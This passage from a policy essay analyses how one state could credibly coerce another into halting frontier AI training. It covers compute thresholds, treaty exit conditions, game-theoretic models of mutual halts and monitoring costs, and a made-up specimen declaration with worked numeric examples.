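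As algorithms improve, dangerous AI also takes less computing power to build, so even a sincere coercer would have a reason to come back and ask for a lower limit on computing power. To the target, this would look like what Schelling warned about, a further demand made after it had complied with the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that any deterrence arrangement for AI is likely to be temporary because algorithms and chips keep improving.

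A ban on research into better algorithms would slow the movement, but the demand would then depend on a judgement about which ideas people may pursue instead of on a number. The coercer has to choose between a clear demand that it will probably need to revise and a vague one that can last. It could partly avoid this choice by fixing in advance when the limit may change and giving the target a say in any change, but a dangerous model might become possible below the limit before the next change.

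Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They conclude that a government could not verify a ban on military AI without intruding deeply into a rival's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

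A coercer's promise that "we do not seek an end to your civilian AI" is hard to apply because it depends on what each system is for. A limit on computing operations avoids that question, but it also forbids any medical research model large enough to exceed it. The coercer would be more believable if it named the existing systems the target could keep.

### Who decides when it is safe

The punishment and the halt need separate conditions for ending. The target can end the punishment by its own acts, such as admitting inspectors. But if the halt ends "when it is safe" and the coercer judges when that is, the target has no assurance that the halt will ever end.

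Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate. None of them lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a member may leave.

Finke considers several tests for when to relax a limit on AI training, most of which could be obstructed. Governments might reject an expert council's verdict because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently. If the test were an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong the limit could stage one. If it were the creation of a joint global AI project, a state whose participation was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

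A fixed expiry date is much easier to verify. However, it has no connection to whether AI has become safe, and developers could use the time to prepare to race. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The need for its consent to an extension is useful to a suspicious target, whereas Iraq had no say in how long its sanctions lasted.

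### Halting while the rival continues

Even a target that believed the punishment would end might refuse to stop because of what its rival could do afterwards. In Powell's model, this commitment problem leads to war only when a single concession sharply shifts the balance of power.

A rival's lead in AI might produce such a shift, and the rival could not easily promise not to use that lead. Vice President Vance had the same worry from the American side. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote him saying he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, since China might not.

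Fearon, who formulated the commitment problem, thinks it is weaker for nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion despite its tiny economy. AI would remove that kind of protection only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence, and he expects neither. A threatened country could add decoys, cut its weapons systems off from outside networks or hide missile submarines in a large lake. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side with the stronger economy doesn't automatically win.

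If he is right, China could halt its AI programme and still be safe from conquest, though it might lose markets and influence. A country without nuclear weapons would not have that protection. In the same volume, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected its nuclear weapons to become useless would still refuse to halt.

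### Demonstrated American restraint

Patell and Guest designed their restraint measures to discourage a preventive attack on America, but the same measures might reassure a country that Washington had told to halt. Rivals fear that America will use its AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

A rival might doubt a promise to stop for two reasons. First, a cost that would restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. Second, US intentions may change, because a new government takes office or because power changes the people who hold it. In one model, a rival attacks if the chance of such a change is higher than the cost of a preventive war divided by the cost of suffering US aggression. If the war would cost 30 and the aggression 100, the rival attacks when the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive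 is above 30 percent.

The model also implies that a rival would learn nothing from money Washington spends regardless of what it does later, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it to avoid an attack and then use its advantage. To be believed, Washington would have to face a penalty for breaking its word that is larger than what it would gain.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures to use together:

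- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be a weak signal by itself, because training does not reliably make models follow such documents and anyone with a copy of the model could cheaply undo it.
- Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Presidents have ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without its approval, and a short attack with new weapons might fall outside a law written for longer wars.
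- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An American government strong enough to trample a rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back.
- Weapons could have built-in limits that stop them from firing first. Rivals would have to verify that the limits worked and that Washington had not built other weapons without them.

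*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a related use of secure chips, to guarantee that one state's AI development will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Such a guarantee would address the fear Fearon considers exaggerated, and might be worth having even if he is right.

Patell and Guest concede that America would find it very hard to prove its restraint to a rival that was certain America would get a decisive advantage and abuse it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or expect it to last only until they catch up. But a country that has been coerced into stopping its own leading projects cannot expect to catch up, so it would need much stronger proof of American restraint than a country that was still competing.

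### A matching halt

If the coercer also halts, the target doesn't have to trust it with a growing advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader halts, the follower catches up after 12 months. If both halt, the follower stays six months behind for as long as both comply.

Gan's game gives each country 2.5 if both halt and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without its rival responding gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore unattractive when the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, because its average payoff is then no higher than the 2.5 from a mutual halt. The best answer to the observability objection is that inspectors do not need to catch every breach if both countries prefer a mutual halt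 to a race. But at 32 percent, about two in three attempted breaches would still succeed.

In this arrangement, the rival punishes by resuming its own AI development, so it needs no bombs or sanctions. Like a deterrer, it shows every day that it is withholding the punishment. In Gan's example, the threat is credible because racing is worth more than waiting. But restarting also raises the risk of catastrophe. By Gan's formula, a government that valued survival more than three times as highly as Gan assumes would rather wait than restart. A government's threat to resume may therefore be less believable the more it fears losing control of AI.

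The halt becomes harder to sustain because both countries keep accumulating chips. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but after a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader then has less time to detect cheating, so monitoring has to become more intensive. After 18.9 months in Gan's baseline, monitoring costs more than the halt is worth. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the bargain impossible from the start.

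Gan assumed the values in the game rather than estimating them. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting in a rival's inspectors, which may be what governments mind most. Each country could also expect the other to race, and then neither would gain by halting alone. How much a halt improves safety depends on what happens later. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual halt cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to develop very advanced AI ends the danger for everyone. If the other country carries on regardless, the chance is 79 percent.

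### People who could break the promise

A matching halt would bind governments, but companies do most AI development. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If an American company kept training large models, Beijing would probably assume that Washington had approved it. The coercer would need inspectors who could enter its companies' sites and a law that covered those companies. Finke expects companies to lobby hard for an early end to the limit.

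Congress has made some sanctions hard for a president to lift, which can make a promise to lift them less believable. It has been much less able to stop a president from using force, so its support would add little to a promise not to attack.

The coercer's allies would also have to join the halt, or the target could fear that the coercer was moving its research abroad. A country outside the agreement could also catch up with its members. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, and therefore recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. That clause reassures a country worried about outsiders, but the target would also know that the coercer can leave in four months.

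Later governments are the hardest to bind. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years. It also left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and then began to leave again. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, before it expired in February 2026. A one-year promise is easier to believe, because the leader who makes it will often still be in office when it ends.

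### A specimen declaration

The declaration below is a made-up example. Countries A and B both have nuclear weapons, and A is slightly ahead in AI. A has imposed sanctions on B's banks and trade and has stopped selling it AI chips.

> (1) Within 90 days, Country B will stop training models with more than 10²⁴ operations and will register every site that holds more than 100 advanced AI chips. (2) We do not seek a change of government in Country B, limits on its armed forces or an end to its use of existing models. We will not ask for a lower limit before the review date. (3) A joint inspection team chaired by someone from a third country will decide whether Country B has complied. If we suspect a hidden site, we will report it to the team and take no action for 21 days while the team inspects it. (4) Half of the sanctions listed in the annex end by law on the day the team confirms compliance.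 The rest end six months later if the team confirms it again, and chip sales to registered sites then resume. We will not reimpose these sanctions on other grounds. (5) Twelve months after the first confirmation, the limit ends for both countries unless both renew it. Declining to renew is not a breach. (6) From the day Country B complies, we and our companies will keep to the same limit and admit the same inspectors. While the team confirms compliance, we will not attack or sabotage Country B's AI sites, and we will oppose any ally that does.

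The demand names specific acts that B can carry out, which should help, since the Stimson Center found that vague American demands fail more often. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need about eight months to reach the limit, so occasional checks might be enough. Inspectors would have to find such clusters through sales records and informers, because satellites would not show them. Publishing the demand could humiliate B's leaders, so A might do better to agree on the terms with B privately and announce them jointly. The matching halt would also help, since B's leaders could present the limit as a bargain between equals.

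A's list of things it does not seek is only words, and there is little evidence that words alone reassure. In Cebul and colleagues' experiment, even a good record reassured respondents only a little. A's officials could also destroy the list's credibility by contradicting it, as Albright did with Iraq. The pledge not to lower the limit is a little stronger, because B can see within a year whether A has kept it.

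The inspection clause removes A's power to decide alone whether B has complied, which was the main defect of the terms for Iraq. It also protects B from punishment over a false alarm. The drawback is a delay that B could exploit. In 21 days, a cluster of 1,000 chips could not quite finish a forbidden run, but B could move a few containers of chips.

The relief clause ties relief to stated acts, as the 1986 law on South Africa did, and puts the details in an annex, as the 2015 deal with Iran did. It offers no relief before B complies, which answers the objection that early concessions invite defiance. After the first confirmation, however, A has only half of its sanctions left to bargain with. The clause restores access to chips last because they make cheating faster. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes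 about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The twelve-month review comes within the 18.9 months that Gan's mutual halt can last, but Finke's five-year period is longer. Finke's period is not directly comparable with Gan's, because Finke assumed a milder limit under which AI would keep improving. An automatic end assures B that A cannot prolong the halt alone. But it protects poorly against losing control of AI, because either country could resume development after a year with no new reason to think it was safe.

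The limits on A are the most valuable to B and the hardest for A to accept. Laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, but a later legislature could repeal them. A also has to let B's experts into its leading companies, and both countries would probably worry about their secrets leaking.

### The declaration with and without a matching halt

Suppose B's programme is worth 20 in income and research, and B would lose 100 under the sanctions. If B halts while A continues, B also expects to lose 40 in later disputes with a stronger A. If A halts too, B expects to lose only 5, because it stays slightly behind. The sanctions therefore have to outweigh a loss of 60 if A continues and 25 if A halts.

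Without the declaration, B puts the probability that the sanctions will continue at 0.9 if it defies the demand and 0.7 if it complies, so complying reduces its expected loss by 20. The declaration lowers the probability after compliance to 0.3. It also makes A look more willing to settle, which lowers the probability after defiance to 0.8. Complying now reduces B's expected loss by 50.

| | A continues its own programme (B needs more than 60) | A halts as well (B needs more than 25) |
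|---|---|---|
| Sanctions alone: complying saves 20 | B refuses | B refuses |
| Sanctions with the declaration: complying saves 50 | B refuses | B complies |

In this example, the declaration works only if A also stops developing AI, and stopping isn't enough if B expects the sanctions to last anyway. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If B feared a stronger A less, as Fearon thinks a nuclear power should, the declaration could work without a halt once the expected loss fell from 40 to below 30. Demonstrated restraint would have to reduce the loss by the same amount.

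B does not need to be certain that A will halt. Its expected loss from complying would rise from 5 towards 40 as it came to think A more likely to continue secretly, but it would still comply if it put the chance of cheating below about 71 percent. B also does not need to be certain that sanctions will end. With a matching halt, it complies if it thinks the chance that sanctions will continue after compliance is below 55 percent. Without a matching halt, that chance has to be below 20 percent, which is a lot to expect of a promise that the next government could break.
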